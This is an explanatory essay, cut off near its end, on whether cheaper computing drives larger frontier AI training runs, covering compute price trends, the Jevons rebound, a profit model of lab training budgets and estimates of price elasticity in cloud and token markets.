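# What could stop cheaper computing from leading to larger frontier AI training runs

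## How cheaper computing has led to larger training runs

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, and training is the computation that finds good values for them. A program gives the model text or practice problems, measures how wrong its answers are, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months across thousands of chips. The computation used to develop or run a model is called compute. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it used. Frontier training runs are the largest of their time.

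Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 57 million hours of chip time, or about 6,500 years on a single chip. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

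Since about 2010, training runs have grown while arithmetic has become cheaper. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI training, finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates fivefold growth a year (uncertainty range four- to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months.

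The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably passed it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations (just under 10²⁷ FLOP) for that model, compared with 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for GPT-1 in 2018. If both figures hold, the record only about doubled between 2025 and 2026, well short of fivefold. Labs publish little about their runs, and two data points are weak evidence of a slowdown, but they are a reason not to assume that the fivefold trend will always hold.

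Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, it rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), so the price of a unit of performance fell by about a third a year (1/1.49 ≈ 0.67). Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales.

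The price that matters to a lab is slightly different: dollars per FLOP actually performed. Morand and colleagues compared reported training times with rated speeds and estimated that chips ran at about 27% of their rated peak for the models in their data. Labs also pay for more than chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, so if every other cost per FLOP stayed the same, a one-third fall in server prices would cut the full price by only a fifth. The true figure is probably between a fifth and a third, because a chip that does more work per watt also needs less building and less electricity for each FLOP. Prices also differ between labs. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase, partly because Epoch AI counts it at Google's procurement cost and not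 at a market price. With those caveats, a fall of a third a year is a usable round figure.

Cheaper computing alone falls far short of explaining the fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs. A lab that spent the same sum on its largest run every year would see that run grow 1.49-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have also risen 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the observed rate. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for about three quarters. This split is rough because the periods behind the rates do not match exactly. Whether cheaper computing led to larger runs therefore depends mostly on why spending grew. Labs may have spent more because each dollar bought more computing, or they may have planned to spend more anyway.

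Labs also use their chips for more than training models for release. Inference means running an existing model, whether for customers, for the lab's own staff, or as part of further training. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models: experiments, generating training data, and the final run that produces a released model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of their total compute into experiments to find out which training recipes work before they commit to a long and costly run.

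Those experiments contribute to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. In an essay on the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Epoch AI puts the rate of progress at about threefold a year for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Matching last year's result therefore takes about a third of the FLOP it took then. Researchers often multiply compute by the gain from better methods since some base year and call the result effective compute. With FLOP growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year.

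### The price of a FLOP and the price of a capability

Reports that AI is getting ten or more times cheaper every year refer to the cost of reaching a given level of performance, not the price of a FLOP. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which by their comparison is six times faster than the price of compute. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

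Other estimates of the decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from about 21,000 posted prices and found that the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens (the fragments of text for which providers charge). Part of the gap between studies probably arises because some track the cheapest model that can just pass a fixed test, which is not what most customers buy. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. It changes by 0.49 log points a year when benchmarks flagged because their questions may have leaked into training data are excluded.

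All of these are prices for using a finished model. The nearest equivalent for training multiplies the yearly gains from cheaper chips (1.49 times) and better methods (3 times), which makes a fixed pre-training result about 4.5 times cheaper each year. A lab could therefore train last year's model again for less than a quarter of what it cost then, but the leading labs have generally not used the saving that way.

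In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) name two uses of such a saving. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance as the investment it requires falls over time. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, so leading actors can go further. Heim and Pilz illustrate the access effect with an image classifier in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

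Falling costs let small firms match older frontier models while large labs build better ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a large lab spends $1 billion a year on its main run, a small firm spends $10 million, and the cost of any given result falls 4.5-fold a year for both. The small firm will match the lab's present model in about three years. By then the lab, still spending $1 billion, will get a result that would have cost about $90 billion at the start, so the small firm will be as far behind as before.

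Heim and Pilz acknowledge that this simplifies by assuming that everyone gets the same improvements and nobody changes what they spend. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than the rest, which widens their lead. A ceiling on useful performance would narrow that lead. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is worth very little. When performance reaches such a ceiling, the access effect continues but the performance effect fades, so cheaper compute spreads old capabilities without giving anyone much reason to train a larger model.

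The performance effect does not require more FLOP either, because a better method improves the result of a run of the same size. The method makes a larger run more attractive only if it still works at that scale, and the Epoch AI essay argues that DeepSeek's main innovations do.

### Jevons and the rebound

The idea that a saving can raise consumption is much older than computers. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical engines and furnaces would not reduce Britain's coal use. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, but their total consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because cheap iron attracted so many new buyers. Economists now call it a rebound when extra use offsets part of a saving, and the Jevons paradox when it more than offsets all of it. For training runs, the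 rebound is the growth in their size caused by cheaper compute. A better furnace resembles algorithmic progress, since both get more out of each unit, while a cheaper chip is more like cheaper coal. Both kinds of saving make the finished product cheaper, and their effect on consumption depends on how much demand for that product grows.

Cheaper computing does not guarantee that demand will grow enough to raise total spending on it. The Epoch AI essay notes that most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency gains do not increase demand enough to raise total consumption. More efficient use of water has often led to more water use, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money. The essay still expects spending on AI compute to rise, because AI could replace human labour on a large scale, and that market is far bigger than any that earlier computing products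 had.

Economists measure this kind of response with the price elasticity of demand, which, for small changes, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If the price falls 1% and buyers purchase 2% more, the elasticity is two and total spending rises. At an elasticity of one, spending stays the same. Below one, spending falls even though buyers purchase more.

The headline growth rates are a poor guide to how buyers of computing respond to price alone. On a logarithmic scale, the fivefold growth in training FLOP is about four times as large as the 1.49-fold gain in FLOP per dollar, which would imply an elasticity of four. But that figure also includes the effects of everything else that happened in the period, including the arrival of ChatGPT and the investment that followed it.

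Morand and colleagues found that the energy used to train models rose exponentially over about a decade, although chips became far more efficient. This is consistent with a rebound, as they say, but it is also consistent with investors growing more enthusiastic for unrelated reasons while better chips slowed the rise in energy use.

### What sets the size of the largest run

Whatever the causes, they have to work through a short piece of arithmetic:

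**largest run in FLOP = (compute budget × share for R&D × share of R&D in the largest final run) ÷ price per FLOP**

The top line is the money that goes into the largest run, split into three decisions. The formula is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself, but it is useful because anything that might stop runs from growing has to affect one of its terms. For instance, a lab that runs short of good training data has less reason to put money into one huge run, so the last share falls.

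Suppose a lab has a compute budget of $10 billion a year. If it spends 60% of that on R&D and 10% of the R&D share on its largest final training run (both percentages are invented), the run gets $600 million. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that buys 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price of compute falls by a third over the next year, the same $600 million will buy about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

To keep the run at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab would have to cut its spending on the run to about $400 million. It could do this by cutting its whole budget to $6.7 billion, R&D's share of the budget from 60% to 40%, or the final run's share of R&D spending from 10% to 6.7%. As long as the price of computing falls by a third a year, runs stop growing only if spending on the largest run also falls by a third a year.

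| Yearly change in dollars for the largest run | Yearly change in FLOP | Dollars after three years | FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| up 3.5-fold (recent trend) | up 5.2-fold | $26 billion | 8.5 × 10²⁸ |
| none | up 1.49-fold | $600 million | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| down 20% | up 1.19-fold | $307 million | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| down 33% | none | $181 million | 6 × 10²⁶ |

A "broken" rebound can therefore mean different things. In the strictest sense, runs stop growing in FLOP, as in the bottom row. Someone who follows company accounts might mean that spending per run stops growing. Someone who follows the compute trend might mean that growth in compute per run slows from fivefold a year to about 1.49-fold, the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

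If a lab spends the same amount on each run and pays the trend price for computing, its runs grow at the pace at which the price falls. In a chip shortage the lab may have to pay more than the trend price, and its runs could then grow more slowly than the long-run trend in chips would suggest, or even shrink. If nothing else has changed, flat spending is hardly a failure of the rebound, since every saving still goes into an equally larger run, which means an elasticity of one. The row in which spending falls by 20% a year is an in-between case. Over three years, spending on the largest run halves, but the run still grows by about 70%.

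Compute budgets are currently rising fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. With budgets growing at these rates and the price of compute falling by a third each year, the largest run would stay the same size in FLOP only if its share of the budget shrank by a factor of 4.5 to 6 every year. For the hypothetical lab above, which spends 6% of its budget on its largest run, that share would be less than 0.1% after three years.

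## What a profit-seeking lab spends on training when computing gets cheaper

When the price of compute falls by a third, a lab can train the same model and keep the savings. Whether it chooses a larger run instead depends on what that run would earn. Hao and Merrill (2026) study this choice in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, using a small economic model of a company that trains one language model and sells its output. They find that cheaper compute leads to a larger run if compute is the company's only constraint. If the company has run out of training data, it trains the same model for less money.

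### How the model works

The company chooses how many parameters (adjustable numbers) its model has (n), how many tokens to train it on (d), and how many tokens of output to sell (t).

Quality is the lesser of two power laws, an^α and bd^β, where n is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and a and b measure how well current methods turn each into quality. Since extra parameters are useless without extra data, the company uses a fixed number of training tokens (ρ) per parameter. Published fits put both exponents at around 0.3, so doubling parameters and data together raises quality by about 23% and takes four times the training compute.

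Training a model with n parameters on d tokens takes about 6nd FLOP, and producing t tokens of output takes about 2nt. If a dollar buys E FLOP, training costs 6nd/E dollars and output costs 2nt/E. For example, training a trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the hypothetical run in the previous section. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, training costs $600 million and each million tokens of output costs $2.

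The company's revenue depends on customers, each of whom needs the model to reach some minimum quality before it is useful. An engineer who wants a large program repaired needs a much better model than someone who wants menus translated. The company can charge ωf(q) − δt per token when it sells t tokens. Here ω is customers' general willingness to pay, f(q) grows as rising quality (q) passes more customers' minimums, and δ is how far the price must drop to sell one more token.

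How fast f(q) grows depends on a parameter γ (gamma), which describes how the customers' minimums are spread out. At γ = −1, each doubling of quality adds twice as much to what customers will pay as the previous doubling, so the amount they will pay rises in a straight line with quality. At γ = 0, every doubling adds the same amount. At γ = 1, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and the amount they will pay approaches a ceiling. The higher γ is, the sooner extra quality stops being profitable.

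For any given model there is a best number of tokens to sell. Once the company sells that number, its profit depends only on the size of the model:

**profit = (ωf(q) − 2n/E)² ÷ 4δ − 6ρn²/E**

The first term is what the company earns from customers after paying for inference. The second is the training bill.

### What happens when FLOP per dollar doubles

Hao and Merrill prove upper bounds on how fast optimal training spending can grow as compute gets cheaper, rather than solving this formula exactly. When compute is the limiting factor, optimal spending grows no faster than E^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ)). Multiplying by E converts dollars to FLOP, so training FLOP grow no faster than E^(2/(1+αγ)).

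When the supply of data is fixed at D tokens, the number of parameters worth training is fixed too. The run then takes the same number of FLOP whatever the price of computing, so spending on it is proportional to D²/E.

Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar doubles about every 1.7 years at the recent pace of improvement. The table shows the effect of one doubling with α = 0.3. The first pair of columns treats the upper bounds as exact, and the second pair comes from solving the profit formula itself for large E.

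| Case | Dollars, at the bound | FLOP, at the bound | Dollars, solved | FLOP, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-limited, γ = −0.77 | ×3 | ×6 | ×1.2 | ×2.5 |
| Compute-limited, γ = 0 | ×2 | ×4 | about ×1 | about ×2 |
| Compute-limited, γ = 1 | ×1.45 | ×2.9 | ×0.9 | ×1.8 |
| Data-limited | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×0.5 | ×1 |

In the example of the $600 million run, the bound at γ = 0 would allow the company to spend up to $1.2 billion on a run four times as large. In the solved version, it spends roughly $600 million on a run twice as large. If no more data were available, it would spend $300 million and train the same model.

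The gap between the bounds and the solution determines whether cheaper compute raises training budgets at all. The solution is easiest to see at γ = 0, where every doubling of training FLOP adds about the same amount to revenue. The company enlarges its run until a further increase would cost more than it brings in. It reaches that point at nearly the same total spending whatever a FLOP costs, so the run grows roughly in proportion to E. In general, FLOP grow as E^(1/(1+αγ)) when γ is below zero and as E^(2/(2+αγ)) when it is above. Hao and Merrill expect that tighter bounds are possible.

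The exponent on E is the price elasticity of demand for training compute. When γ = 0, this elasticity is two under the bound and one in the solution.

In this model, cheaper compute leads to larger runs at every value of γ, as long as compute is the only scarce input. Suppose customers care so little for extra quality that each doubling adds only an eighth as much as the one before (γ = 3). Doubling FLOP per dollar would still make the most profitable run about 1.6 times larger, though the company would spend about a fifth less on it. Weak demand for quality shrinks the budget, but by less than the price falls.

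Data can play that role, but the perfectly flat result comes from the bicycle assumption. In the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, parameters and data can partly substitute for each other, so a larger model trained on the same text is still somewhat better. With that law in the same profit formula and data fixed, FLOP grows roughly as E^0.77 once data are the main source of error. Doubling FLOP per dollar would then make the run about 70% larger and cut spending by about 15%. So even a hard limit on data might slow the growth of runs without ending it, at least until extra parameters improve the model too little to notice.

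### Whether labs already spend more than the model justifies

Hao and Merrill compare their bounds with growth rates from Epoch AI's website in May 2026: training compute up fivefold a year, FLOP per dollar up 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency up threefold. At γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default, the bound is 4.11-fold a year, so they conclude that training is growing faster than profit alone would justify. At γ = −1, the most generous case they consider, the bound is 7.59-fold. The break-even point is a γ of about −0.77, where each doubling of quality adds about 1.7 times as much as the last. If data are the limit, training budgets should be shrinking as compute gets cheaper, and the actual growth looks plainly excessive.

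The fivefold figure counts FLOP, but the bounds are in dollars, so the two can't be compared directly. Epoch AI estimates that spending in dollars has grown 3.5-fold a year, which is below 4.11 and so passes the test at γ = 0. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gets a similar figure, 3.57, by dividing fivefold growth in compute by a 1.4-fold gain in hardware. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated slower growth over a longer period, with the cost of the most compute-intensive models rising 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

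It does not pass for long, because the treatment of algorithmic progress errs in the other direction. The calculation lets the product of a and b triple every year. In the model's own quality formula, with α = 0.3, that would cut the FLOP needed for a given quality about 39-fold a year. The measured saving is threefold, which corresponds to a rise of only about 1.39-fold in the product. Correcting this lowers the bounds a lot, and solving the formula exactly lowers them further:

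| Justified yearly growth in training dollars | γ = 0 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound as published | 4.1-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Bound with algorithmic progress corrected | 1.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Solved for large E, same correction | just over 1-fold | 1.8-fold |

Every figure in the last two rows is below the actual growth of 3.5-fold. The newer estimate of hardware progress, 1.49-fold a year, raises the corrected bound at γ = −1 to about 3.4, which is still slightly too low. The published conclusion that spending has grown faster than the model allows therefore still holds, though for different reasons, and even a γ of −0.77 is not enough to explain that growth.

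This doesn't necessarily mean that labs are wasting money, because the test holds ω, customers' general willingness to pay, constant from year to year. In reality, more firms learn to use AI each year and build it into their software, so the market for an AI model of a given quality grows. In the economic model, doubling ω roughly quadruples the optimal training budget at γ = 0, because the company sells twice as many tokens at twice the price. If ω grew about 1.9-fold a year, that alone would justify the observed rise in spending, even if compute got no cheaper.

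Labs may also have started out spending far less than the most profitable amount. The test compares growth rates, and a lab that is catching up to its most profitable budget can reasonably increase its spending faster than that budget grows. Both explanations attribute most of the past growth in spending to something other than the falling price of compute, and both would matter less over time, as the market filled up or the labs caught up.

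Hao and Merrill also consider what would happen if FLOP per dollar stopped rising, as the computer scientist Tim Dettmers expects. Their bounds drop to threefold a year at γ = 0 and 4.66-fold at γ = −1. In this case the bounds can be compared directly with the present fivefold growth in FLOP, since at a constant price a run five times larger costs five times as much. Keeping up that growth would cost more than the model allows, even before any correction for algorithmic progress.

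The model can also be checked against the share of revenue a lab spends on training. In the model, if 1% more training FLOP raises revenue by 0.3%, the most profitable training budget is 30% of revenue. The share is about 30% at γ = −1 and α = 0.3, and at γ = 0 it shrinks slowly as quality improves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a deliberately simplified example of the industry in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In it, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers who bring in $150 billion, and uses the other half for training. Training then takes a third of revenue, slightly above the top of the model's range, although that $50 billion would also have to cover research.

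Amodei gave diminishing returns as the reason for not raising training's share of compute further. Moving from 50% to 70% would make the training effort only 1.4 times larger, and he thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. If returns are logarithmic, as he assumes, the training budget settles at a substantial share of the business and then rises and falls with revenue. Cheaper compute would make the run larger but give the lab little reason to raise that share.

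### How much customers will pay for better models

How much the lab spends on training therefore depends heavily on γ, which nobody has measured directly. The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). It gave professional tasks to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, each randomly assigned to one of 13 language models or to none. A tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model cut the time a task took by 6.3%. A roughly constant gain for each tenfold increase is consistent with γ = 0, if customers pay in proportion to the time they save.

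The quality of the finished work did not improve with newer models, even though the models' unaided output improved with scale. So the people using them seem to have stopped once the work was good enough, which would suggest a γ above zero for jobs of this kind.

But the experiment could not measure the effect that γ mainly represents, which is new customers arriving when a model meets their minimum requirements. Every participant did an assigned task of about 26 minutes through a chat window with few tools. A model that can work alone for a day on a programming job would have shown little of its advantage on such a task, and weaker models cannot serve the customers who pay for that ability.

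Demand for the most capable models varies by use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, analysed business use of language models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. Programmers mostly bought models close to the frontier, while people who used models for role-play and translation mostly bought much weaker ones. For many uses, the extra ability of the best models did not seem to justify their price. Yet the average price paid per token stayed about level while models of any given ability became far cheaper, which means many buyers put their savings into better models.

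A single γ for the whole market is probably too crude. The size of the next frontier run depends most on customers whom existing models cannot yet satisfy, since everyone else can buy an older or smaller model. So demand among programmers is better evidence than demand for translation, and it suggests a lower γ than the market average.

Some people in the industry would put γ lower than the model allows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature" and that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill find the first claim poorly defined. Its nearest equivalent in their model is a γ below −1, which they exclude by assumption. At γ = −2, doubling FLOP per dollar would raise optimal spending about 2.8-fold and the size of the run almost sixfold. If Altman is right about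 value, cheaper compute is a much stronger reason to scale up than in any of the cases in the first table.

### What the model leaves out

The company in the economic model has no competitors, so it gains from a better AI model only because customers will pay more for it than for the old one. In the real market, Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter in December 2025, and the most popular model usually held its place for only a few months. Competition reduces the profit from any given level of quality, which gives labs a reason to do smaller runs, but it also means they lose more by falling behind. For the few leading labs, the pressure to keep up probably pushes spending above what a monopolist would choose.

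The model treats training data as free. If each token instead had a price that did not fall with the price of compute, data would eventually make up most of the cost of a run. Further savings on chips would then make less and less difference, and runs would level off in size. A lab that pays for its data therefore moves towards the data-limited case even if there is always more to buy. This effect would be weaker if labs could make useful data with compute, because the price of data would then fall too.

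The model of lab spending omits reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A lab can use cheap compute for reinforcement learning without a matching supply of new text. Including it would increase the predicted response to cheaper compute, most of all in the data-limited case, where the model otherwise predicts none.

The rule that parameters and data must stay in proportion also excludes a real option for labs, which is to train a smaller model for longer. This takes more compute in training but less for every later answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training allows ten times less inference at the same performance, the lab can use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20.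 By this reasoning, labs should spend similar amounts on the two, so if cheaper compute leads customers to use many more tokens, it becomes worth training more as well. The economic model misses most of this effect because its customers want only a limited number of tokens even when tokens are free. However, by the estimates that Epoch AI cites, training on extra data can reduce inference compute only by about a factor of five.

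Finally, the profit formula assumes that the company knows exactly what its customers will pay, whereas real labs order data centres years ahead and have to guess. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought compute for a boom that came one year late, and Fortune (2026) reported this as his reason for spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies. A lab that fears ruin more than it values an equally large gain will buy less compute than the formula predicts. It may also keep part of the savings when prices fall, especially if its recent revenue was lower than expected.

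## Estimates of how demand for computing responds to price

The economic model in the last section gives a lab's price elasticity of demand for training compute as about one, but only under an untested assumption about what customers will pay for quality. Estimating elasticity from how buyers react to prices would avoid that assumption. Researchers have done this for rented servers and language-model tokens, with most estimates between 0.5 and 2, but nobody has done it for frontier training runs.

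### The crude calculation

The quickest estimate divides the logarithm of the yearly growth in the size of training runs by the logarithm of the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar. It came to 4 earlier, when FLOP per dollar was taken to grow 1.49-fold a year. With the lower figure that Hao and Merrill used, 1.37-fold, it is ln 5 ÷ ln 1.37, or about 5.

The same calculation in effective compute gives a much lower ratio. Effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year (5 × 3) while its price has fallen 4.1-fold (1.37 × 3), and ln 15 ÷ ln 4.1 is about 1.9. The ratio is lower because ln 3, the yearly gain from better methods, is added to both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards one, and not because buyers behave differently. If methods had improved tenfold a year and nothing else had changed, the ratio would have been 1.5.

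None of these numbers is an elasticity, because budgets also grew as labs and investors came to expect much more from AI. With every term in logarithms, the growth of runs splits like this:

**growth of runs = elasticity × fall in price + growth of demand at a constant price**

Only the growth of training runs and the fall in price are known, so any elasticity fits the record as long as growth in demand at a constant price explains the rest of the growth in runs. The table uses fivefold growth in runs and a 1.49-fold yearly gain in FLOP per dollar.

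| Assumed elasticity | Yearly growth in demand at a constant price that fits the record | Yearly growth in runs if only the price changed | Yearly change in spending in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1-fold | 1.22-fold | down 18% |
| 1 | 3.4-fold | 1.49-fold | none |
| 2 | 2.3-fold | 2.2-fold | up 49% |
| 4 | almost none | 4.9-fold | up 3.3-fold |

With the 1.37-fold figure, cheaper hardware directly accounts for about a fifth of the growth in the size of training runs, measured on a logarithmic scale, slightly below the earlier estimate of a quarter. Growth rates alone can't show how much of the increase in budgets was a response to cheaper computing.

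The elasticities in these rows imply very different growth rates for training runs. If demand at a constant price stopped growing but chips kept getting cheaper, runs would still grow 2.2-fold a year at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would grow 22% a year and budgets would shrink. For runs to stop growing at that lower elasticity, demand at a constant price would have to fall by about 18% a year.

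Demand also affects price, which makes it harder to estimate how buyers respond to price changes. When labs order more chips than factories can make, sellers charge more, so high prices and high sales appear together and buyers seem barely sensitive to price. Economists call this an identification problem. They usually address it with an instrument, which is something that changes the price but does not otherwise affect how much people want to buy, such as a fire at a chip factory.

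### Rented computers

The closest market that researchers have studied is cloud computing, in which firms rent processing from companies such as Amazon. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016) compared it with the older businesses of selling and renting out servers. It found that demand for servers barely responded to price, while demand for public cloud services was modestly elastic.

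Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give a price elasticity of demand of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. They were studying whether Bitcoin would use less electricity if its miners did useful calculations. Paying miners for useful work acts as a subsidy for computing, and in their basic model electricity use rises if the elasticity is much above one. They found estimates only for particular cloud markets, not for computing in general.

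The cloud was still new in 2013, and many firms were moving work there from their own machines. A price cut that speeds up this move raises Amazon's sales more than it raises total computing, so the estimate of 1.2 is probably too high for computing as a whole.

Later cloud estimates are lower. Hull and Sattath cite a 2026 working paper in which Jin, Peng and Wang estimate average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines (rented slices of a server). The elasticity exceeded one for only one category of large customers, and only slightly. Hull and Sattath also cite a 2025 paper in which Brand and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between ordinary machines and cheaper "spot" machines, which the provider can take back at short notice.

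Some of these estimates may be too low because customers are slow to switch. In *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare*, Jin (2026) used private customer records to study switching between products in the same series, from the same provider, in the same data centre, which should be easy. Many customers still did not switch, mainly because of how their own organisations work rather than obstacles created by the provider. A short study will miss whatever these customers do later. Estimates are also biased upward when a price cut on one group of machines attracts work from other groups, because this looks like new demand even if total computing stays the same.

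If the cloud estimates hold when prices fall by as much as a third, customers would spend 18% less at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8% more at 1.2. Spending on frontier training has been growing 3.5-fold a year, so either these markets are a poor guide to demand for frontier training or nearly all of that growth was caused by something other than cheaper computing.

### Tokens

Tokens are closer to an AI lab's business, and their prices have fallen much faster. Demirer and colleagues studied business use through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, and estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one. In the short run, customers can send more requests but have little time to build new products around a lower price.

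*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found demand inelastic overall, using OpenRouter's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens. It compared how much people used models with what the models cost after discounts on repeated text. Expensive models are usually better, so this comparison may understate how much customers respond to price. If one model costs ten times as much as another and gets the same traffic, its customers may care about price a great deal and still think it worth the money.

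Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tried harder to separate price from quality. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its web pages, and matched them to list prices and test scores. Among models of similar capability and speed, a model that costs 1% less has a share of tokens about 0.7% larger. Capability matters far more than price. Halving a model's price goes with a share about 60% larger, while a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies the share by about fifteen.

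Zhang and colleagues hoped that DeepSeek would provide a natural experiment. In January 2025 it was selling its V3 and R1 models at roughly a tenth of its rivals' prices, which might have forced the most expensive rivals to cut theirs the most, but rivals barely changed their prices. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation for 26 eight-week periods, most of the estimates were between 0.49 and 0.85, and the one for DeepSeek's period was in the middle. The method was measuring the ordinary difference between cheap and expensive models, not a reaction to DeepSeek.

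An elasticity of 0.7 also doesn't fit how companies set prices. A seller facing an elasticity below one could raise its price by 1%, lose less than 1% of its sales, and earn more while serving fewer tokens. It should keep raising the price until the elasticity is above one. Elasticities inferred from estimated profit margins are 1.4 to 1.9. The few times developers changed a model's list price give an estimate of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49. Across all the methods, estimates range from 0.7 to about 2, so it is unclear whether demand is elastic even in this well-documented market.

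These figures describe how customers choose between models. The rebound depends more on whether cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them for each job. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a 10% lower price went with about 1.2% more tokens per request when they used one instrument, but almost 2% fewer when they used a larger set. They concluded that they could not determine even the sign of the effect, and set it to zero in the rest of their analysis.

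Coding agents' token use rose from 41,000 per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, as quality-adjusted prices fell. But customers also give longer and harder jobs to better models, so the increase could have come from improved capability rather than lower prices. The two effects are hard to separate because the fall in token prices comes almost entirely from new models. Existing models seldom get cheaper, so there are few cases in which the price changed but the product did not.

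Records of individual customers would help in estimating how demand responds to price. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses daily records of tokens and spending by model for millions of anonymous OpenRouter accounts, from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper is about stock returns, but the same records could show how an account's use changes after a price cut. New uses would still make the effect of price hard to isolate. Agents that call outside tools went from using almost no tokens in 2024 to using about half of them, while the price of an agent's token fell. Cheaper tokens may have encouraged people to use agents, or better models may have made agents worth using at almost any price.

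OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. Its customers are mostly developers who can change models easily, and its data leave out large firms with negotiated contracts and people using the labs' own apps. The data therefore probably exaggerate how readily the average customer switches to a cheaper model.

Some published elasticities are assumptions. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) added AI computing to a model of the US energy system. They assumed a price elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7, based on studies of internet services and Bitcoin adoption, and also tested 1.2. Changing the elasticity moved projected electricity demand by no more than 5%, so they concluded that demand responds weakly to price. However, they held the energy needed per FLOP fixed in those tests, so the price of computing probably changed too little for the elasticity to matter.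 The result is therefore very weak evidence of how real buyers would react to a large fall in price.

### Why these numbers do not measure demand for frontier training

Studies of cloud and token markets can average over many customers. Only a few labs carry out frontier training runs, and they do so rarely, so a change of strategy at one lab could have a much larger effect than a year's change in prices. These labs also buy enough chips to affect the market price.

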